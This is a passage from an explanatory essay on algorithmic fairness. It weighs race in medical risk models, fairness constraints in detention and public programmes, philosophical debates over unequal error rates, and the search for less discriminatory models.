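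Most patients are not close to the cutoff, so they get the same recommendation whether or not the model uses race. The two models' recommendations matched for 84% of Asian patients, 93% of white patients, 96% of Hispanic patients and 97% of Black patients. Using race was worth an average of $1.50 per person: nearly $8 for Asian patients, $1.60 for white patients and almost nothing for Black and Hispanic patients. Even among the 16% of Asian patients whose recommendation changed, the average gain was only about $48.

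Coots and colleagues conclude that these gains may not justify using race if doing so has serious drawbacks, such as reducing trust in medicine. Coots and Goel worked on both diabetes papers, and the later calculation suggests that leaving out race does much less harm than the 14% figure implies. A separate team also found a small effect in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024), which used records on 477,558 patients. Leaving ethnicity out of the team's model reduced the benefit to Asian patients by 32 points, from 9,435.

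*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to three other diseases. The table shows benefits per 10,000 people. A benefit of 1 equals the value of treating or screening one person who needs it, before subtracting costs.

| | Same decision with or without race | Benefit of the blind model | Extra benefit from using race |
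|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

These estimates assume the models that use race are accurate. They also rely on blind models made by averaging the race-specific predictions, whereas a developer building a blind model from scratch could add other useful information.

Including race in the model matters more when treatment is scarce. Suppose there are only enough statins, drugs that help to prevent heart disease, for the quarter of patients at highest risk. The cut-off for treatment rises to a 12% risk, although patients benefit from statins once their risk reaches 7.5%. A Black patient whom a model that ignores race wrongly places just below 12% misses a treatment that would probably have done a lot of good. In this scenario, Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would add about 80 per 10,000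 to Black patients' benefit, on top of 533 per 10,000 from the race-blind model.

An accurate estimate that uses race can also work against a disadvantaged group. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* examines a lung-cancer tool that offers screening to people who would gain at least 16.2 days of life on average. Without race, the tool substantially underestimated African Americans' risk of dying from lung cancer. With race, it also predicted that they would die sooner from other causes, which reduced the estimated benefit of screening. As a result, some African Americans narrowly missed the cut-off, with an average gain of 15.5 days. The study's solution is to keep race in the model but also offer screening to people who would have qualified without the shorter life expectancy associated with their race, so that no group can lose eligibility.

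### Medical formulas that worked better without race

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood partly from the level of creatinine, a waste product. For years, the standard formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result. This made Black patients look healthier and delayed their referral to specialists and their placement on the transplant waiting list, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*.

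In 2021, national guidelines removed race from the formula used to estimate kidney function for transplant listing. From January 2023, another policy required hospitals to restore the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. Candidates can collect waiting time once their kidney function is 20 or below. According to SRTR, the national transplant registry, a candidate qualifies for the correction if a test result was above 20 under the old formula but would have been 20 or below under a formula without race. The hospital then backdates the candidate's place in the queue to the date of that test.

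HealthDay reports that by June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, with a median of 1.7 years. Black candidates received 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings after the change. The increase came right after the policy began and then levelled off, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A separate before-and-after comparison by UNOS (2024), which manages the waiting list, found that a newly listed Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year had risen by 3.2 percentage points.

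These figures measure the effect of restoring lost waiting time, which goes further than changing the formula. The UNOS comparison may also reflect other improvements, since deaths on the waiting list fell for every group. Because kidneys are scarce, moving some candidates up the queue moves others down, even if the total number of transplants rises.

Removing the adjustment for Black patients from kidney function formulas seems to have done little harm to their accuracy. In an English study of people with moderate kidney disease, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, removing it from the older formulas did not significantly reduce their accuracy for Black participants. The newer race-free formula based on creatinine alone was less accurate for Black participants than for white ones. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, helped more than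 either including race or leaving it out, and the formulas that used it showed no sign of a difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

Lung tests are an even clearer case. The older standard compared patients with healthy people of the same race. If a group's lungs are worse on average because of illness or poor living conditions, this comparison makes damage look normal. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, switching to a single standard for all races raised the recorded severity of disease for 22.8% of Black patients and lowered it for 19.3% of white patients. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients at one centre. The lung function of Black patients reclassified from normal to abnormal changed over time much like that of patients rated abnormal under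 both standards, which suggests that the new classification was right.

Whether a medical formula should leave out race depends on the formula. Blood tests confirm that race helps to predict who has diabetes, but the race adjustment in lung tests seems to have hidden disease. Medicine is moving towards leaving race out. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor welcomes new guidelines that do this for heart-disease risk. The calculations by Coots and colleagues suggest that leaving race out will usually do little harm where patients and doctors decide about treatment together, and more where a score is used to ration treatment.

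### Equal screening rates and equal misses

The other two constraints change who gets a test even when every risk estimate is right. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find that using the diabetes model with race included and a 1.5% risk threshold for everyone would mean screening 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of white patients. About 85% of all patients would be screened, so one way to equalise the rates is to screen the riskiest 85% of each group.

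| | Threshold for white patients | Threshold for Asian patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best decision for each patient | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Equal screening rates | about 1% | about 2.5% |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.9% | 2.5% |

Under equal screening rates, white patients with a risk between 1% and 1.5% would get tests they don't need, while Asian patients with a risk between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss tests they do need. The policy harms both sets of patients, but it harms the Asian patients more. Coots and colleagues value the loss from a missed test at $40 for a patient with a 2% risk, and the loss from a needless test at about $13 for a patient with a 1.25% risk.

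Equalising false negative rates has nearly the same effect. With a single threshold, the model misses 1.7% of white patients who have diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients who do. The thresholds in the last row bring both rates to 0.7%. For every 10,000 Asian patients with diabetes, the model would then miss about 70 instead of fewer than 10.

The original gap arose because more of the white patients with diabetes had a risk close to the threshold (infra-marginality), not because of a harsher standard. The rule also doesn't specify the common error rate. A health system could equalize the rates without missing more Asian patients by lowering the white rate to match theirs, but it would then have to test many more white patients at very low risk.

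### The price in public safety

Critics of fairness constraints argue that applying them to decisions about whom to jail leads to more crime. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues made this case with the Broward County data in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017). According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, they argued that an unconstrained algorithm best protects public safety, so meeting the common definitions of fairness must in theory sacrifice some of it.

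The invented court with two levels of risk jailed everyone with a 60% risk of reoffending, 500 people from the first group and 200 from the second. It released the 1,300 people with a 20% risk, of whom 260 would reoffend.

Now suppose the court must jail equal shares of both groups and still has 700 places in jail. It has to jail 350 people from each. It therefore releases 150 people in the first group with a 60% risk and jails 150 people in the second group with a 20% risk in their place. The number of released people who reoffend rises from 260 to 320. Of the 150 additional people jailed from the second group, 120 would not have reoffended.

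The number of additional people who reoffend under a constraint like this equals the number of people swapped multiplied by the difference in risk between those who leave the list and those who join it. Here it is 150 × (60% − 20%) = 60. If the two sets of people had risks of 42% and 38%, the same number of swaps would add only six. In theory, the constraint always increases reoffending if the court was already making the best use of accurate scores, and the size of the increase depends on the people near the threshold.

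### Four programmes where equality cost almost nothing

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured how much accuracy is lost under a fairness rule in four settings where an organisation could help only some of the people who needed it. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to the 500 people most likely to be booked into jail again. San Jose, California, needed to choose which apartment buildings to inspect for serious safety violations. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to reach 10,000 students at risk of dropping out. The fourth setting was a hypothetical effort to help 1,000 projects at risk of not being funded on a crowdfunding site for teachers, based on public data from the site.

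Because these programmes offer help, the researchers focused on false negatives, measuring the share of people in need in each group whom a model would reach. In Kansas, the ordinary models reached white people in need at a rate about 50% higher than the rate for non-white people in need. In El Salvador, the gap between students of the usual age for their grade and older students was as large as 250%.

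To reduce these gaps, the researchers gave each group its own threshold and kept the total number of places the same. They chose the thresholds using one period's records and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to do. The groups became much more equal in all four settings. The share of places that went to people who turned out to need them changed by less than one percentage point, which in Kansas means fewer than five of the 500 places. Combining the best model for each group was more complicated and worked no better. It did worse for Hispanic people in Kansas, probably because there were too few of them to choose a model reliably.

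Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that when places are very scarce, the people just above and just below the cut-off both have a high risk, so exchanging some of them loses little accuracy. Small changes in the thresholds are also enough to close the gap. The researchers expect larger losses in programmes with more places, or where the data predict much less well for one group than for another. The data do predict much less well for borrowers with thin credit files, so a lender shouldn't assume that its loss of accuracy would be as small.

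In the ride-to-court simulation by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, dividing rides more equally also reduced court appearances slightly, but for a different reason. The simulation's Black defendants lived farther from the courthouse, so their rides were more expensive. With a budget of $10,000, the most efficient plan produced 730 extra court appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black defendants. Giving them half the rides reduced the extra appearances to 710.

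These results are good evidence that an agency offering scarce help should try equal error rates before deciding they aren't practical. They are weaker evidence about detention, because none of the four settings involved punishment. The outcomes can also be affected by label bias. A jail booking, for example, depends on what the police do as well as a person's mental health.

### Does the cost disappear with a better measure of crime?

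*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai) replies differently to the public-safety argument. It argues that safety should be measured by crimes, especially violent ones, rather than by rearrests. If label bias makes a model overestimate how much crime Black people commit, a fairness constraint that lowered their scores would make the model worse at predicting rearrest and possibly better at predicting crime.

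This could be right. If two groups reoffend equally often and only the policing differs, equal detention rates would make decisions more accurate. But if one group does reoffend more often, equal rates could overcorrect. That risk is greatest for violent crime, because the evidence of skewed arrests is much weaker there than for drug crime. Violent crime is also the kind that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say matters most.

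The article's experiments don't test the argument. According to its appendix, the models learned to predict whether COMPAS had given someone a high or a low score. Imposing equal decision rates reduced accuracy from 76% to 53% for Black people and from 82% to 78% for everyone else. But a prediction counted as accurate if it matched COMPAS, so these drops measure how much less often the constrained model agreed with COMPAS, not how much crime it would have prevented or allowed.

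Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then checked the predictions against records of who was rearrested within two years. They count a low-risk prediction as the "positive" result, so their "false negatives" are people wrongly flagged as high-risk. The table here adds up their figures for 1,244 people, 441 of whom were rearrested. Each constrained model has its own unconstrained model for comparison.

| Model | Flagged as high-risk | Of these, rearrested | Of these, not rearrested |
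|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Equal decision rates | 23 | 20 | 3 |
| No constraint | 431 | 290 | 141 |
| Equal error rates | 219 | 180 | 39 |

The model with equal decision rates wrongly flagged only three people because it classified 98% of people as low-risk. Any model can treat two groups equally by flagging almost nobody. A court might have good reasons to detain so few people, but it could do that by raising the threshold on an ordinary score. The comparison therefore mixes up the effects of greater leniency and the fairness rule.

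The equal-error model was right about 76% of people, almost the same as the unconstrained model. But it flagged only half as many people, so the comparison has the same flaw. A fairer test would compare it with an unconstrained model that also flagged 219 people. The equal-error model's error rates were also unequal when measured by rearrest. It wrongly flagged 7.5% of Black people who were not rearrested, compared with 2.7% of others.

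The article also reports that ordinary models amplify the bias in the COMPAS data. On a measure where 1 means the groups do equally well, the COMPAS scores were at 0.48 and the model's predictions at 0.38. This can happen just because the model has to give yes-or-no answers. If 60% of people with one set of characteristics have high scores and 40% of people with another set do, the most accurate answers are "high" for everyone in the first set and "low" for everyone in the second, which turns a difference of 20 percentage points into one of 100. The finding is a good reason to give judges probabilities rather than labels, but it doesn't show that COMPAS itself amplified a bias in arrests.

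### Can race cause a risk score?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that race itself causes higher COMPAS scores. They compared Black people with similar people of other races, using several matching and weighting methods, and estimated that being Black raised a person's score by 12% to 19%.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues doubt that such effects have a clear meaning. To say that race caused a score is to say what the score would have been if the person had been of another race, and nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can change the name on a loan application to see how a lender responds, but they can't change race on COMPAS's violence scale because it isn't one of the five items. They would have to imagine how the person's life would have differed, including whether the person would have grown up on the same street, with the same number of police and the same arrests. Any difference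 in arrests would be part of the effect of race, but if the arrests would have been the same, the researcher should hold them constant.

The article says that its comparison controls for criminal history, but its list of variables contains no measure of it. The list includes age, sex, marital status, language and legal status, along with a recommended level of supervision that probably depends on the score. COMPAS uses criminal records, and two people who match on the listed variables could have very different ones. The comparison therefore can't show that race caused the 12% to 19% difference in scores. Chouldechova's comparison of people who did not reoffend is more informative on this point because it allowed for prior offences, and it still found a gap.

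The article's lending example, an earlier study that Khern-am-nuai wrote with Zou, has a similar problem. A constraint on approval rates raised the number of Black mortgage applicants whom a model approved from 4,722 to 12,494, while accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points overall and 15 points for Black applicants. But the model was predicting whether real lenders had approved each application, so lower accuracy means only that it disagreed with them more often. Some of those disagreements would be improvements if the lenders had refused creditworthy Black applicants, but many of the new borrowers would default if the lenders had been right. The study has no repayment records to show which is true.

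### What the two sides disagree about

The dispute is partly about what to compare a constrained model with. The theoretical loss in performance is measured against the best possible rule, which no constraint can improve at its own task. But agencies rarely have that rule. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and others, who argue that a prediction problem almost always has several models of about equal accuracy, some with smaller disparities than others.

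Suppose a court using its current tool releases 320 people who reoffend, and two groups' detention rates differ by 30 percentage points. The best tool anyone could build would reduce the number who reoffend to 260 and leave the gap at 30 points. A third tool would reduce the number to 280 and the gap to 20 points. A reformer can truthfully say that switching from the current tool to the third would make the court both fairer and safer. A critic can use the same numbers to say, also truthfully, that choosing the third tool over the best one would mean 20 more people reoffend.

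A fairness rule's effect on accuracy can also differ from its effect on welfare. Blinding changes the recommendation for one in six Asian patients but does them little harm, because a test makes little difference to patients near the threshold. Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy, but their swaps probably did little harm to welfare too, because each person who lost a place was replaced by someone who needed help nearly as much. In detention, by contrast, a court that equalises its rates by jailing more low-risk people harms them without benefiting anyone else in their group.

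The remaining disagreement is about facts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that arrests are a biased measure of crime, and Corbett-Davies and Goel still think that the groups in Broward County differed in risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate than others. If the difference in risk is real, equal detention rates would mean jailing some less dangerous people while releasing more dangerous ones. If the difference comes from policing, much of the supposed harm to public safety disappears. Better models of rearrest can't settle this, because they would be trained on the same arrests.

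## Are unequal error rates unjust, and who should set the trade-off?

Suppose better data settled the dispute about arrests by showing that Black defendants in Broward County did have a higher average risk of reoffending. People would still disagree about whether COMPAS wronged the Black defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of whom it flagged as risky. The wrong is hard to identify, and even a leading defence of comparing error rates treats a gap between groups as a warning sign, not an injustice in itself. If no formula settles what fairness requires, someone has to decide how much equality between groups is worth. A small survey about rides to court tested one way of asking the public to weigh that trade-off.

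### The complaint of people wrongly flagged

ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS rests on something like four premises:

- A defendant who would not reoffend gives the court no good reason to detain them.
- A high-risk flag harms that defendant by making detention more likely.
- People who would behave the same way should have the same chance of suffering this harm, whatever their race.
- If the false positive rate is higher for Black defendants, a Black defendant who would not reoffend has a higher chance of suffering it.

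The first two are hard to deny. The fourth treats a group's average as a person's chances, although it looks like a definition. In the invented court with two levels of risk, the false positive rate was 33% in one group and 11% in the other, but nobody in either group had a 33% or an 11% chance of wrongful detention. The court was certain to jail anyone with a 60% risk and release anyone with a 20% risk, whichever group they came from. The rates differed because the first group had more people at 60%.

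In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi raise a similar objection to Sune Holm's defense of such measures, which relies on a principle of fairness from the philosopher John Broome. They argue that in this setting the principle requires equal chances for actual individuals, which equal rates for groups don't guarantee.

A defender of the complaint could reply that the relevant chance is the one a person has when the court knows only their group and how they would behave. That chance is higher in the first group. But courts never decide knowing only these two things, so the reply must explain why this chance should matter to a particular defendant. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) offers part of that explanation. It identifies conditions under which equal error rates are equivalent to "envy-freeness", the economic idea that nobody should prefer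 the treatment someone else gets. Where those conditions fail, a gap in error rates need not give anyone a reason for envy.

### Hellman's argument from the ratio of errors

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) starts with how a decision-maker balances the two kinds of error. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John of a crime but find him liable if Bill sues, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than making one pay damages. The English jurist William Blackstone put the balance for criminal trials at ten guilty people freed for each innocent person convicted. A decision rule can therefore be stated as a required level of confidence or as an acceptable ratio between errors.

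A court would plainly be treating people differently because of race if it demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt against white defendants but only a better-than-even chance of guilt against Black ones. Hellman argues that the same is true of a court that accepts different ratios of errors for white and Black defendants. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate was about 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants and about half the false negative rate for white defendants, so a wrongful flag seems to count for less under COMPAS when the defendant is Black.

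Hellman then accepts that this appearance is misleading because of infra-marginality. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, a court applying its usual standard would free far more of them than it normally does, and its ratio of errors would change even though its standard had not.

A gap in the ratio still gives an agency an extra reason to spend money checking its data, and a reason to hesitate before relying on the data even if they are accurate. Suppose Black pupils left school early because their schools were worse, and a tool counts leaving early as a sign of risk. The state would then be using one injustice to justify treating its victims worse in another setting, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. A parole board does something similar if it holds a prisoner longer because he was abused as a child and victims of child abuse reoffend more often.

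These examples are persuasive, but they don't depend much on error rates. The abused prisoner has the same complaint whether or not the board's errors fall equally on two groups. Unequal error rates may draw attention to compounding injustice, but equal rates would be no evidence that it is absent.

Hellman is less convincing on calibration. She argues that calibration concerns what an official should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what the official does. But an official who acts when a score passes a threshold is acting on that belief. A judge who misreads a woman's COMPAS score, for example, may detain her by mistake. Hellman concedes that accurate beliefs often matter for action, and here belief and action seem too closely connected for calibration to be irrelevant to fairness.

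### Can benefits to others make up for the errors?

Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, proposes judging a tool by whether it does a racial minority more good than harm overall. Much violence happens within racial groups, so when a released defendant attacks someone, the victim is often of the same race. A tool that wrongly flags more Black defendants might still benefit Black people as a whole by preventing attacks on them.

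Hellman answers with a hypothetical exam. An A is about equally reliable for both sexes, since 75% of the women and 76% of the men who get one know the material. But 22 of the 38 well-prepared men get a C, compared with 6 of the 66 well-prepared women. If misgrading these men leaves more jobs open for unskilled men who never took the exam, the unskilled men benefit, but that does not make the exam fair to the men who took it.

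Huq and Hellman are partly answering different questions. A court might be right to use a tool because it prevents serious violence, and still owe something to the people it wrongly detains. The exam example also makes Huq's view look worse than it is, because protection from assault matters much more than slightly less competition for a job.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to show with a thought experiment that unequal error rates need not involve any unfairness. Each person in a population is randomly assigned a coin and then a room. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses that chance as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It does not use the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. Hedden assumes that the coins land heads exactly as often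 as their labels say.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions overall | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The algorithm makes twice as many mistakes about people in room B because their coins are closer to even. It also fails Hellman's test, because the ratio of its false positive rate to its false negative rate is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden lists, it satisfies only calibration. The impossibility theorem can't explain these failures, since the base rates are equal.

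If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require that criterion. One clear case is enough to show this, so the example doesn't need to be realistic. Hedden argues for calibration because a score that means different things for two groups seems to treat people differently because of their group. He thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and he allows that violating the other criteria may be evidence of another fault, such as reliance on a stand-in for race.

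Robert Long similarly argues in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021) that equality of false positive rates does not track anything about fairness and is therefore an incoherent standard. The earlier example makes this plausible, since extra drug arrests lowered a group's false positive rate, but it would be odd to say that they made the court fairer.

### Are people like coins?

In the best-known reply, Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi deny that a result about coins carries over to people. Hertweck (2023) summarises their paper in *People are not coins*. The label on a coin is information about that coin alone, whereas a risk score is based on how other people with similar records behaved. The four authors consider this a moral difference, so fairness may require a criterion of risk scores that it doesn't require of predictions from coin labels.

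Hedden had partly anticipated this reply. In another version of the example, real people are given a well-calibrated score for reoffending and randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. This version does use predictions based on other people's records, so the reply can't rest on that feature alone.

The rooms in Hedden's example have no effect on anyone's coin or criminal record, whereas race affects where people live, how police treat them and which schools they attend. Hedden acknowledges this difference. His example shows that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, but it can't show that they are fair when belonging to the group helped create the risk.

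Some also doubt that fairness requires calibration. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) compares the moral arguments for calibration with those for equal error rates and finds that examples favouring either one don't generalise, so fairness may require calibration in some settings but not in others.

### An unequal past

Mayson argues that the problem lies in prediction itself, which assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate model of arrests will predict more arrests of Black people. Mayson compares prediction to a mirror. An algorithm reflects the past more clearly than a judge's intuition does, so returning to intuition would hide the inequality without removing it. Adjusting the scores until they look equal would distort the reflection.

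This seems right about any single target, but some targets reproduce more past inequality than others. When Elzayn and colleagues changed the simulated target of tax audits from credit overclaims to total underreporting, the racial gap reversed, even though the country's history was the same. This is consistent with Mayson's account, in which the choice of what to predict is the key to racial disparity.

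Once the algorithm has a good target, Mayson thinks the best way to address the remaining inequality is to change the response to risk. If a high score brought help instead of jail, a wrongly flagged defendant would have much less reason to complain. Hellman agrees, though both expect such a change to be difficult.

### Is comparing groups the wrong question?

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial gap in its errors. Equal error rates would not remove two objections: courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, and defendants might still have no practical way to challenge a score.

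Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One tool that scored video interviews gave the same person a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool like that could treat every group equally and still be worthless. In the Netherlands, an automated system wrongly accused people of welfare fraud, which brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan sees the lack of a proper appeal as the main fault in that case.

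Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most of the usual definitions of bias measure departures from what would maximise the decision-maker's profit, a standard that has little to do with the interests of disadvantaged people. Kasy would instead study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare, both between groups and within them.

Narayanan and Kasy are right that equal statistics can't make a practice just. But comparing groups has uncovered serious faults, including the care-management tool that overlooked sick Black patients and the IRS's focus on auditing tax-credit claims. In a textbook with Barocas and others, Narayanan endorsed using fairness measures to diagnose problems but rejected using them as constraints. That is better than abandoning the comparisons, and it is close to what Hellman and Hedden conclude.

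### Rules as ends and rules as means

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues distinguish between treating a fairness rule as an end, to be followed whatever the results, and treating it as a means, to be followed only while it leads to better outcomes. People often mix the two. An opponent of using race to predict diabetes might say that it is simply wrong to decide by race, or that doing so spreads false beliefs about biological differences. Anyone who makes the first objection is treating the rule as an end and must accept that some Asian patients will miss a useful test. The second objection treats the rule as a means, so evidence that the harm was small could refute it.

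Detention makes the choice harder. Suppose the first group in the invented court has more high-risk people because the state gave them worse schools. The court could equalize false positive rates in two ways. It could jail 200 more low-risk people from the second group, 160 of whom would not have reoffended, or release about 333 high-risk people from the first group, 200 of whom would reoffend. The first option helps nobody, but someone who values equal rates for their own sake would still have to consider the court fairer in one respect. They could reject that option as cruel, but they would then be relying on a value other than equality.

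*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) distinguishes justifying a measure of fairness from justifying the technique that enforces it. Two techniques can produce the same equal rates by harming different people.

Someone who treats the rule as a means to good results can dismiss the first option. But if the single threshold produces the best results, they must accept that people whom the state failed at school will also spend more time in its jails. They can give more weight to harm to disadvantaged people, which might favour releasing some of them, but they can't work out how much more weight to give from the rule they started with.

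### Twenty court appearances

The ride-to-court simulation by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues involves the same question with lower stakes. In its imaginary city, 5,000 white and 5,000 Black residents have upcoming court dates, a ride costs $5 a mile, and everyone who gets a ride comes to court. The most efficient plan gave Black residents about 30% of the rides and produced 730 extra appearances, while an even split produced 710.

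Each of the 20 lost court appearances could put someone in jail. But the efficient plan gives Black residents fewer rides largely because of where they live. "Equal" could mean equal rides or equal spending, and giving Black residents half the rides would probably take more than half the money.

The researchers put the choice to 144 Americans online, in a sample matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents saw a graph showing how each option would affect jailing. Only 19% chose the efficient plan. The most popular answer was an even split, but many people wanted to give Black residents more than half the rides, and the average share respondents gave them was 55%.

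With 144 people polled, the 19% could easily be off by six percentage points, but a large majority would still be against the efficient plan. The poll therefore gives agencies good reason not to assume that the public wants only to maximize appearances. An official who chose the even split could also cite it as evidence that the choice was not eccentric.

The survey can't show that the even split is right, because a majority can be wrong about what it owes a minority. It also doesn't show what defendants want, although they are the ones who would go to jail. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call such answers only one input into a decision and say that there is no general recipe for identifying whom to ask. The even split reduced the extra appearances by less than 3%, and many respondents would probably have chosen differently if it had reduced them by half.

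### Turning a preference into an objective

An algorithm can't act on "most people prefer an even split" until someone translates it into a quantity to maximise. Let v be the chance that a person will miss court without a ride, so that a ride adds v appearances on average, and let k be the cost of the ride. The efficient plan ranks everyone by v / k and buys rides from the top of the list until the money runs out. To shift rides towards Black residents, the agency can add a weight w to v for each Black resident and subtract it for each white resident:

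- Black residents: (v + w) / k
- white residents: (v − w) / k

Suppose a white resident has a 40% chance of missing court and needs a $10 ride, and a Black resident has a 60% chance and needs a $20 ride. With w = 0, they score 0.040 and 0.030, so the white resident comes first. With w = 0.1, they score 0.030 and 0.035, so the Black resident does. A developer can raise w in a simulation until Black residents get the share of rides that the public chose.

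Officials can also consider whether they agree with the trade-off that a weight implies. With w = 0.1, moving one ride from a white to a Black resident is worth 0.2 of an appearance to the agency, so it would give up one appearance to move five rides.

The agency first has to combine the survey answers. The most common answer was a 50% share and the average was 55%, so the method it chooses affects who gets a ride. It must also decide whether to fix the share of rides for Black residents or the weight. If long trips became more expensive, fixing the share would increasingly reduce court appearances, while fixing the weight would let the share fall.

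As Narayanan recounts, the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that people can't rank their values in the abstract and discover them only by choosing between particular policies. This is a reason to expect trouble with either approach. The survey fits Lindblom's view because it shows people actual options. But if he was right, a weight from one city's survey may be wrong for another city, or for the same city after fares change.

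### Who should choose?

Statisticians who build these tools have said it is not their place to settle such questions. *What is “Fair”?*, a 2018 article in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes Richard Berk, who has developed risk tools for courts, and his co-authors as saying that the trade-offs "will fall to stakeholders". It also reports that Narayanan asked philosophers for guidance on how to resolve them.

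By 2025 Narayanan had changed his position and argued that these questions should be settled through democratic politics, broadly understood to include public debate. People will resist a fairness criterion if they find its results unacceptable, however good the philosophical argument for it. Without that political process, often nobody openly decides. Narayanan's example is organ transplants, where algorithms have come to prioritise maximising the benefit from each organ over other ideas of who deserves one, with little public awareness or debate.

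If the choice is left to politics in criminal justice, voters may give too little weight to the harm of jailing other people, because most of them don't expect to be defendants. A survey by Megan Stevenson and Mayson, which Narayanan describes, tries to avoid this problem by asking people to imagine themselves on both sides. Respondents chose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given amount of time in jail.

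Answers like these can set a threshold for detention. If people think a robbery is five times as bad as a month in jail, jailing someone for a month to prevent one is worthwhile only if the chance of a robbery is above 20%. If they think the two are equally bad, the robbery would have to be certain. Stevenson and Mayson's respondents thought even short jail stays were so harmful that, by the researchers' estimate, no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain. But answers about imagined jail stays are weak evidence, and other methods might give a lower threshold.

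## What can an agency do besides constraining the model?

An agency can sometimes find another model that is just as accurate and less unequal. Searches have found such models in practice, though companies don't always adopt them. An agency can also test its tool on live cases, collect better data, offer more places, or respond more gently when the tool flags a case. Live testing matters because a correction that works on old cases can fail on new ones, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications.

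### Choosing among equally accurate models

Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and 60 of each would repay. It can choose between two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved who would repay | 60 | 55 |
| Men approved who would default | 20 | 10 |
| Women approved who would repay | 40 | 45 |
| Women approved who would default | 0 | 10 |
| Gap in approval rates | 40 points | 10 points |

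With either model, the lender makes 100 good loans and 20 bad ones, and the model correctly classifies 160 of the 200 applicants. Most prediction problems have many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. The fewer mistakes the models make, the less they can differ, and the less choice the lender has between them.

A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer model B and may never build it. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have to look for less discriminatory models before using one that burdens a protected group. Developers already try many combinations of inputs and settings to improve accuracy, so comparing disparities at the same time adds little work. Outsiders who challenge a model rarely have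 the data to make this comparison themselves.

The main example is Upstart, an online lender that let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants, so it looked for alternatives with smaller disparities by testing every subset of the model's inputs and adjusting its settings. Because any measure of performance is uncertain, the monitor treated an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's. Several models with smaller disparities met this standard. Upstart said the monitor's alternative would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate and declined to adopt the approach. The search had taken nearly two years, and Upstart had changed its model in the meantime.

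Searching for a less discriminatory model helps more in some cases than in others. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, retrained models 100 times on random samples of the same data, picked the one with the smallest disparity and tested it on new cases. On a dataset of people's incomes, this reduced the gap in selection rates by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model and by about 1 point for another, which also became slightly more accurate. On a small German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, they found no significant improvement.

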